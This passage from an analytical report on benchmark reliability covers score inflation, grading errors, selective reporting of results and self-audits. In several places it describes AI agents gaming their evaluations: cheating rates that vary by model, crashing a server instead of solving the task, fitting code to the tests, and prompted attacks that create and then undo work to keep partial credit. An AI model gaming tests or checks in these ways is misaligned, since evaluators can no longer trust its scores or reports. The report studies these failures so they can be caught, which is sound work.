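Shao and colleagues measure how far a shortcut raised a score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. They had suitable comparisons for five cases, and the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from an empty submission that got full marks. These figures show how much a working shortcut can raise a score, not how much the average score is inflated. Two of the cases came from another benchmark team's account of problems it had met during development, and a third was a test that Shao and colleagues constructed. The Frontier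 Science figure of 0.447 matches the gap between logs that closely followed the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the rest, which averaged 0.403. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the same agent without the paper, because the trials that found the paper may have differed in other ways.

### Partial credit for work that the agent undid

Some benchmarks give partial credit for progress on long tasks, which creates another way to inflate a score. Suppose an agent has to create a customer record and then update an order. If the grader awards points for every milestone ever reached, the agent can create the record, delete it and keep the points.

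In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured score inflation by comparing pairs of trials with equal real progress. In both trials of a pair, the same goals were met at the end and the agent was responsible for meeting the same ones, so any difference in score was inflation. They used 18 small tasks in a simulated database and prompted a DeepSeek model to find sequences of actions that would score higher than an honest attempt. The model produced a valid pair for 15 of the tasks.

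A grader that rewarded past milestones gave the manipulated trials 0.252 more credit on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.154 to 0.351. The difference was more than 0.10 in ten of the 15 pairs. Two language-model judges inflated scores less on the same pairs, by averages of 0.022 and 0.017. When the attacker targeted each judge directly, average inflation rose to 0.069 and 0.048.

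Yang and colleagues prompted the attacks, so their results measure how exploitable the graders are, not how often agents would do this unprompted. The inflation is simple to fix when the grader can inspect the final state of the environment. Grading only the goals still met at the end removed it completely, which was guaranteed because the pairs had identical final states. Grading only full completion also removed it, but ignored the real progress that partial credit is supposed to measure.

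### Errors that lower scores

A team that looks only for cheating will find only errors that make scores too high. Checking passing trials for cheating would not have revealed the scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks, which understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Wrongly failed trials can affect scores more than cheated ones, as in τ-bench, where removing 25 airline tasks that reviewers judged faulty nearly doubled the average score.

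A grader can also fail an agent for finding a better solution than the expected one. Anthropic reports that this happened to Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, when the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome.

Repairs and other changes to a benchmark can move results up or down, as METR's later revision of its tasks shows. METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Most of the removed and updated tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes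 these changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to chance, so they do not show how much the repairs alone affected results.

Correcting errors in only one direction can make a score less accurate. Suppose four of the invented team's 50 passes depended on cheating, and the grader wrongly failed four other trials. The errors cancel out, so the original score of 50% is correct. An audit that looked only for cheating would lower it to 46%.

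### Why one correction factor cannot serve all models

It would be convenient to measure the average effect of cheating once and subtract it from every score. But models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Under the baseline prompt, Kouremetis and colleagues found rates from zero to 65.2%, including these:

| Model | Baseline trials with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.0% |
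| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% |

The rates differ almost fourfold even between the two Claude models. A correction large enough for Claude Opus 4.8 would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's score far too much. The rates also measure attempted cheating, which can differ greatly from how much cheating inflates scores.

The same audit shows that applying one correction factor to every model can misstate individual scores. Across all 22 models, 63% of baseline passes were clean. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 tasks, so multiplying by 0.63 would give both about 12 clean passes, but GPT-5.5 had 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 had eight. Subtracting each model's own cheated passes can also mislead. It puts GPT-5.5 seven tasks ahead, but with the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes and GPT-5.5 had 17, a difference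 small enough to be due to chance.

The rate of cheating varies with the benchmark as well as the model. CAISI's tool found cheated passes in 0.3% of its Cybench logs but in 4.8% of its logs from a private version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. A low overall rate can hide a larger effect on one model. Five of o4-mini's passes on SWE-bench Verified came from fitting the code to the tests, which raised its score by one point. CAISI found no such cases for the other four models.

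Instead of applying a correction factor, evaluators can review each model's logs. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability tests and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. METR runs each task six times, producing about 1,000 logs per model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR flags suspicious logs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those logs and decide on any score changes. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

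A team with less money can begin with a random sample of 59 passes. If careful readers find no cheating in the sample, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passes involved cheating. That may be enough to decide against a full audit for cheating, but the team would still need to sample the failures for errors that lower the score.

### Labelling the same logs

CAISI (2025) has called on evaluators to standardise their methods and share what they find. To settle the dispute over Cybench, they would first need to stop using one word for several different events. For every trial, a shared form could record separately whether the agent:

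- tried something that the rules prohibited, or that the designers had not intended
- obtained an answer or some control over the grading
- used it in the work that the grader credited
- would have passed without it

The Dreadnode audit mostly measures the first of these, and CAISI's measures something close to the third. To measure the fourth, someone has to rerun the agent with the shortcut closed, because a log doesn't contain that information. Each task needs several runs, since the result of a single trial depends partly on luck.

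Several teams should then label the same logs without seeing each other's labels. The sample should include passes and failures from all three audits, with the models' names and the original labels removed. If CAISI's reviewers also found cheating in about 78 of Dreadnode's 210 baseline passes, the gap would have to come mainly from differences in the models and test conditions. If they found it in only ten, differences in definitions and detection methods would explain most of the gap. At ten minutes per log, each team would need 35 hours to read all 210.

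## How far selective reporting distorts comparisons

A score free of cheating and grading errors can still mislead if the developer chose it because it was the best of several. Developers can choose which variant of a model to submit, which runs and settings to report, which benchmarks to mention, and which other models to compare against. The best-documented dispute is about the choice of variants, and it concerns chatbots rather than agents.

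### Choosing among model variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's rank from its Arena Score, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating competitors' strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

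Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests directly from the site in early 2025 and looked for unreleased models competing under false names. Meta had 27 such models in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants this way and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

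Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta gained because they could not see the private scores, so they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single variant would have. The simulated variants differed in ability, so some of this gain came from finding a better model rather than from luck.

They also ran two experiments on the real site with models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

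Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could therefore easily be due to chance, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. The 38-point gap between the different versions has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 72 points, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

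### LMArena's reply

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its strongest objection was about the size of the effect. In an early version of the simulation, private testing could add more than 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this number depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores were spread. The paper's main text now gives the 50-point estimate for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for ten.

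LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if luck is the only difference between variants. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best-of-k formula gives an average gain of 14 points for 50 equally good variants. An 11-point gain means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, which is a small advantage but could still move a model up a few places where scores are as close as in the Aya-Vision experiment.

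LMArena adds that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. If the original 3,000 votes stay in the score, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point gain to 6.6 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point. This is a good defence of Chatbot Arena but not of an ordinary agent benchmark, which has fixed tasks and gets no new evidence after publication.

The reply is less convincing about gains that do not come from luck. LMArena argues that a substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a variant that appeals to Arena visitors may not be better at other work, and a rival that tested only one variant had no others to choose from.

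The two sides disagree about whether everyone had that opportunity. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not make this clear.

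Another disagreement is largely about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the figure at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate that these received 8.9% of the site's data and that open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training materials may be secret, received another 29.7%. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

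LMArena accepted some of the paper's five recommendations in part:

| Recommendation | LMArena's response |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score permanently | Continues to publish results only for publicly available models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; if a developer tests more than ten at once, the score will be provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive |
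| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | Will explain retirements more clearly, but does not promise equal rates |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience |
| List every retired model | Will mark retired models |

The reply does not dispute the count of 27 variants or give their scores, which would show how much Meta raised its published result by choosing among them.

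### Choosing among runs and settings

The clearest evidence about settings comes from ARC-AGI-3, an agent benchmark made up of simple games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so only with a special set-up that adapts the test to OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%, according to results from the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

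The set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each move from only its past actions and brief notes. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been.

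ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize tested it on private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
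| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Choosing the best reasoning level added only 1.6 points to the average of the six scores in the adapted set-up, compared with 18 points in the standard one. Switching from the best standard result to the best adapted one added another 37.2 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000.

Both set-ups have a reasonable purpose. OpenAI argues that the adapted one matches how people use its models in its products. ARC Prize wanted every developer's model to use the same minimal interface, which makes models easier to compare. A uniform interface may still suit some models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize's interface was an older type that lacked useful features.

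ARC Prize published both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the set-ups differ. Reporting only one result could have distorted comparisons. With both available, a company that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's tools can look at the 100%, while someone comparing it with a rival can look for a result under the same conditions. Developers can also see from the 29.7-point gap how much the model depends on the software around it.

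The choice can even reverse a ranking. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Someone who saw only the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra would think it was 21 points ahead of Claude, but under the same conditions it was almost nine points behind. Comparing the two fairly as finished products would also require a set-up adapted for Claude.

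### Choosing among comparison models

Disclosing a setting helps only if it is reported with the score. When GPT-6 Astra launched, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had used the adapted set-up and Sol the standard one. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage left out this difference.

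The mismatched scores give Astra a lead of 92 points. On the standard set-up, its lead was 55 points. With adapted settings for both models, it might have been about 60, judging by Sol's 38.3% on the public games, although Astra's score came from the private ones. Astra was far better in all three comparisons, but the mismatch exaggerated its lead by more than half.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening summary. The Next Web points out that the adapted set-up uses documented features available to any developer, and ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. The misleading comparison therefore spread because people repeated the scores without the settings, not because anyone kept the settings secret.

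A lead can also be hard to judge when a rival's result is missing. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted at the launch that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Readers could see how far OpenAI had improved on its earlier model, but not whether it had overtaken a leading competitor. A standard score for Fable 5 would not have been enough to judge the 99.9% either, because the harness can also affect scores. According to The Next Web, a harness built by Nvidia took another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

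Scores in the launch post also changed after publication. The Next Web describes a *Fortune* investigation that compared saved copies of the post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anthropic's Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Another change gave GPT-5.6 Sol a higher score on a hacking benchmark, obtained at a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

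According to The Next Web, the changes mostly favoured Astra, but its examples are mixed. The first two changes favoured Astra, at least temporarily, while the third helped an older model in the comparison. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark also rose. This is weak evidence that OpenAI selected results to make its new model look better. The changes do show why a revised comparison needs a dated explanation. Without one, outsiders cannot tell a corrected mistake from a switch to a more convenient setting.

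Some launch results had too little detail to check. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that the technical document accompanying Astra omitted the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot calculate how much the score could vary by chance, let alone judge the settings.

### Choosing among benchmarks

Because models have different strengths, developers could also make a model look better by reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images.

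To make such predictions, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ converts the result into a percentage along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

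Ho and colleagues then tested for a reporting bias. They counted a benchmark as "reported" if any of eight large AI developers had ever publicised a result on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. If developers trained for the reported benchmarks or chose them because their models did well, the estimates from the reported group should be higher.

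They were higher by an average of 0.12 units, or about 2.6 months of progress at the 0.55 units a year by which the best models were improving. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. These random splits often produced a similar gap, and the average p-value was 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

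That result does not rule out a sizeable bias. Ho and colleagues do not report how large an effect their test could have detected, but their results allow a rough estimate. A difference of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level only if the true difference was at least about 0.27 units (two-sided) or 0.39 units (one-sided), which is equivalent to six to eight months of progress at the frontier.

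The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have found a gross exaggeration of AI progress, but it could easily have missed a smaller bias that would still change the order of these models.

The test is also limited because it counted a benchmark as reported for every company if any one of them had publicised a result on it. Suppose Anthropic favoured coding benchmarks and Google favoured image benchmarks. Both kinds would be in the reported group, and each company's advantage on its favourites could offset the other's. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a particular company leaves out its own weak results.

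At least four of the nine reported benchmarks involve agents: Cybench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Others test mathematics or video understanding. The finding therefore covers a mix of abilities, and the sample is too small to estimate the bias for agent benchmarks separately.

It is hard to tell from a missing score whether a developer has reported results selectively. EconoTimes (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work. According to The Next Web, the research company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of the same general kind. This makes selective omission possible, but does not show that OpenAI ran GDPval and disliked the result. Outsiders can at least test the released model, which they cannot do with an unreleased variant.

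### Leads that are too small before selection matters

Hidden selection can only overturn a lead that looks convincing to begin with. Yang and Chen checked how often leads looked convincing on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged each model's scores on six question-answering benchmarks. They had results for 395 models on 28,659 questions.

They examined 394 claims that one developer's model was better than the model ranked next to it from another developer. They divided each lead by its standard error, calculated from the two models' answers to the same questions. A lead had to be at least 1.645 standard errors to pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level.

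Only three of the 394 leads passed. The rest lacked statistical support even on the generous assumption that each developer had tested only one variant. Most were far below the threshold. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the leads were below 0.78.

Yang and Chen then asked whether the three remaining leads would survive if the developer had secretly tested 27 variants. Only one survived the Bonferroni correction. Using their sensitivity curve with a minimum correlation of 0.56 between variants, they rejected two leads and could not assess the third, because the leading model's results were too similar to its rival's for the method to work at that correlation.

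These numbers cover only comparisons between neighbouring models, which usually have almost equal scores when hundreds are ranked. A model near the top may still be clearly better than one in the middle, so the 99% figure does not apply to all comparisons on the leaderboard. The 394 claims are also not independent of each other, since most models appear in two of them, once with the model above and once with the model below.

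The result shows that chance was enough to make most neighbouring ranks uninformative, but not how many developers selected their variants. Agent benchmarks have the same problem. Huang's analysis of SWE-bench Verified could not separate 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries. For close rankings like these, readers should check the uncertainty first and consider hidden variants only if the lead is larger than that uncertainty.

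### What would settle the size of the effect

The evidence is strongest for settings, which changed an agent's score on the same benchmark by 30 points or more. The direct experiments on variants tested chatbots and included too few submissions to estimate a typical gain. They are also a poor guide to agents, whose scores depend on long sequences of actions and more elaborate scaffolds.

The most useful new evidence would be complete lists of the runs developers made before a launch. The automatic run lists described earlier would work if they covered every harness. Each list should include abandoned runs, every variant and setting, and benchmarks the developer tried but did not report. It should also include runs of rivals' models, because a developer could run a competitor's model several times and report a low score.

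With these lists, researchers could compare each published score with the average of the alternatives. The difference would reflect both luck and real improvement, since a developer has good reason to release its best variant. An outside evaluator could separate the two by running the published agent on new tasks and measuring how much of its advantage remained. The evaluator should also run a few older agents on both sets of tasks to check whether the new tasks are easier or harder.

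Researchers would need data from many launches to detect this inflation. Suppose selection raises scores by an average of 2 points, and both the original benchmark and the new set have 500 tasks. For an agent that passes about half of them, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Researchers would need around 20 independent launches for an 80% chance of detecting the inflation, and more if they also had to estimate how much the two sets differ in difficulty.

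LMArena could provide some of this evidence sooner, because it collected the votes on developers' private variants. Without naming unreleased models, it could publish the number of variants tested before each past launch, their scores when the developer chose one, and the released model's score from later votes alone. Agent developers would have to supply their own records, because they do much of their testing on their own machines.

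## Whether a team can audit its own benchmark

Only developers can supply records of their unpublished runs, and often only a benchmark's builders can explain why a task works as it does. People with an interest in the outcome therefore have to do much of the checking.

A team has real advantages in auditing its own benchmark. It knows what it wanted each task to test, can read every log, including those too dangerous or confidential to release, and can rerun a suspicious trial the same day. Teams have also published findings against their own interests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team threw out runs it had paid for, and OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified after auditing tasks it had helped to select.

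A team that knows a task well can miss gaps in its instructions, and if it holds the logs, it decides which ones to read closely and which to publish. The team also usually gains sales, funding or reputation from a good result, so an engineer who has found three bugs that lowered the score may stop looking.

These incentives make bad news from a self-audit more convincing than good news. Suppose half of all benchmarks are badly flawed, and self-audits give a clean report to 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones. A clean report then raises the chance that a benchmark is sound from 50% to only 60%. If outside audits also cleared 90% of the sound ones but only 20% of the flawed ones, a clean report would raise it to 82%.

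### Five ways an audit failed silently

A team can get its audit wrong even when it isn't trying to make itself look good. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the mistakes they made while checking five safety benchmarks. The study shows how a checking procedure can fail, but it provides no direct evidence about agents, because the benchmarks consist of questions and short texts and the two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, used no tools.

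The team edited 200 items from each benchmark in three ways. Some edits changed only the format, such as capital letters or answer labels, and others only the wording. Neither should affect the score much. The remaining edits changed what the item was about, for example by turning a toxic sentence into a harmless one, which should usually change the answer. If F, W and C are the average sizes of the score changes from format, wording and content edits, the audit's main statistic is

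R = C / max(F, W, 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means the score changed more with content than with presentation. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when presentation makes no difference.

Li and colleagues report five kinds of failure, all of them invisible in the final numbers:

| Failure | What went wrong | How it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Lost edits | The team updated one program that builds prompts, but the scorer used another, so some format edits never reached it | The model seemed indifferent to format |
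| Unreadable answers | Pattern-matching software recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong | Changes in phrasing looked like changes in knowledge |
| Unfaithful scoring | On a test of social bias, the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice | A score of 99% looked like fairness but meant a near-total preference for stereotypes |
| Broken pairing | The error estimate resampled original and edited items separately, although each edit belongs to one original | The margins of error were unreliable |
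| Mismatched metric | On another bias test, a fair model should give the same answer when a person's ethnicity changes | A ratio of zero could mean a broken benchmark or a fair model |

The evidence for broken pairing is the weakest. It comes from a model the team later dropped, and it includes no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

The team introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing the lost edits, when it changed how it scored ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text. The new scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to the words for "toxic" and "non-toxic", but the software returned only the 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither word was among them, so the scorer used a default label. Format and wording edits then had no effect on the score, while content edits changed it by 0.2. The formula turns those figures into a ratio of 20, which looks like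 an excellent result. The team noticed the error only when it inspected the raw probabilities. After another repair, the two models' ratios were 8.2 and 11.2.

Across all ten pairs of model and benchmark, the repairs changed seven verdicts. The original numbers had looked good enough to publish.

### Why none of the ten results could pass

Li and colleagues set six conditions that a result must meet before anyone treats it as confirmed:

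| Condition | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | fewer than 20% lost; at least 95% of answers readable where software extracts them | partly in place |
| The model beats guessing | unedited score at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | in place |
| Presentation has some effect | F or W is at least 0.02 | in place |
| Uncertainty respects pairs | each original stays with its edited versions | in place |
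| The benchmark's purpose is clear | a label states whether content edits should change the answer | proposed |
| Repairs are tested | someone inspects the scorer's output, and a test catches the old bug | proposed |

Three of the ten pairs were ineligible because the edits missed the scored text or the ratio did not suit the benchmark. Another three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical condition. The last two, both on the TruthfulQA benchmark, met every condition the team had put into practice. Their ratios were 13.0 and 8.3, with 95% intervals entirely above 1.

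Li and colleagues still classed those two as exploratory. A result had to meet all six conditions to be confirmed, and two of the conditions were only proposals, so no result could have been confirmed whatever the data showed. As Li and colleagues stress, the lack of confirmed results therefore doesn't count against the benchmarks.

The rule was cautious, but the team also decided when each condition was met. It had already labelled the purpose of most of the benchmarks and written tests for three of its bugs. A less cautious team might have declared the last two conditions met and announced two confirmed results from the same data. Even a confirmed result would have been limited, because the ratio does not measure whether an answer changed in the right direction. The team had planned a human check that could have addressed this, but dropped it.

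### The self-audit chronology

Li and colleagues want any benchmark audit used as evidence for regulators or buyers to include a chronology of the auditors' own mistakes. For the invented 100-task benchmark, the chronology might record a faulty fix to the grader. Suppose the team stops the grader from passing agents that did nothing by requiring a file saved after the trial began. Regrading the published run removes four undeserved passes, but the grader now rejects honest work on three other tasks because a slow clock makes the files look too old.

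| What the chronology records | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type of failure | G-07; grader rejects correct work |
| Date and method of discovery | 12 March; an engineer read every verdict that the repair had changed |
| Results affected | three tasks, all agents |
| Symptom that a reader would have seen | a score of 43% |
| Origin | introduced by the repair of 10 March |
| Repair and test | compare the files' contents instead of their times; a test that the faulty grader fails |
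| Effect on the main result | from 43% to 46% |
| Current status | fixed |

The chronology should also include the total number of entries, the number that came from repairs, and the reasons any faults remain. According to Li and colleagues, nobody can audit an entry that omits the symptom or the effect on the result.

The team's own published chronology falls short of this standard. It has 11 entries and marks the ToxiGen error as self-introduced, but it condenses the discovery dates, affected results, symptoms and effects, and refers readers to files that the team had not yet released. The main text supplies some of the missing details. The team also states in the chronology that three faults remain unfixed, but marks only two entries that way. The third fault, a weakness in some of the edits, is mentioned elsewhere in the paper but has no entry.

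A chronology would suit agent benchmarks too, because a search for cheating can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the harness truncates long logs, the search may find nothing because the cheating happened after the cutoff. But the team writes the chronology, so it can omit embarrassing entries as easily as it can omit embarrassing runs. Dated bug reports in a public archive would make such omissions harder.

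### The CORE-Bench rescoring

Teams also have to decide which results to check. In late November 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, had scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published research.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and that some of the grading was wrong. The team spent three days checking and confirmed both findings, as Kapoor (2025) explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching scaffolds raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

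Some of the grading errors came from a method meant to make grading more careful. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other errors arose because the questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. The percentages fit scores of 35 out of 45 before the corrections and 42 out of 44 afterwards, which suggests that the old grader had already accepted one of the eight answers.

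The errors mattered little when the team built CORE-Bench, because the best agents then scored about 20%. They began to matter when an agent could do nearly all the tasks, sometimes by valid methods the team had not foreseen. An audit at release would probably have missed the errors, so teams need to repeat their audits as agents improve.

### Surprising results get checked and expected ones do not

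The corrections to CORE-Bench were reasonable, but they all fixed errors that had made one model's score too low. Kapoor's post does not mention searching for undeserved passes or regrading other models' answers. The previous best score, 51% for Claude Opus 4.1, came from a different scaffold and the original grading. The gap between 51% and 95% therefore reflects differences in scaffold, grading and scrutiny as well as in the models.

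Even honest people check results unevenly. They look harder at a number that seems wrong, so errors that produce the expected number go unnoticed. The 42% for Opus 4.5 was a little odd, since the older Opus 4.1 had scored nine points more in the same scaffold. But chance could easily produce a gap of that size on 45 tasks, and the team published the score without finding the problem. The check came when someone from the company that makes the model questioned the result.

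A team that checks only its own agent's failures can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose the invented team scores 50% and its rival 56%. The team reads all of its own agent's failures and finds four that the grader wrongly rejected, which raises its score to 54% and shrinks the gap to two points. If the rival's failures contain four similar errors that nobody looked for, the true gap is still six points.

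Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later audited CORE-Bench in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, using language models to search the logs of passes as well as failures for errors. They found 15 errors in tasks or grading, and 20 tasks that an agent could pass by a shortcut, such as reading a result already saved in the project's files. They repaired or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, bringing the total to 39.

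On this version, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%. The difference from 95% does not show how much the shortcuts had helped, because it could easily be due to chance and the tasks had changed. Another agent scored 100%, which supports the team's earlier announcement that agents had solved CORE-Bench. But the December check could not have established that the benchmark was solved, because it had not ruled out shortcuts in the tasks that Opus 4.5 passed.

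Even the later audit was more likely to miss undeserved passes than undeserved failures, because people read the log of every failure but read a pass only if a language model had flagged it. The team could have corrected for this by also reading a random sample of unflagged passes. When comparing agents, reviewers should read the same proportion of each agent's passes and failures, with the agents' names removed.

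### OpenAI's undisclosed role in FrontierMath

Readers can allow for a team's interests only if they know about them. Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath test in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the test, up from a previous best of 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

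Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them and their solutions.

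Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

None of this shows that OpenAI used the solutions to improve o3's score. The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial test, because a model that had benefited from the other 250 should do worse on the 50 problems whose solutions were withheld. But for a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so only an advantage of 13 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

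The contract also limited who could check the benchmark. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. That left most of the search for errors to the two organisations with an interest in the benchmark.

Epoch AI eventually found many errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. An earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gave the known rate of uncorrected errors as 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the team released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original set.

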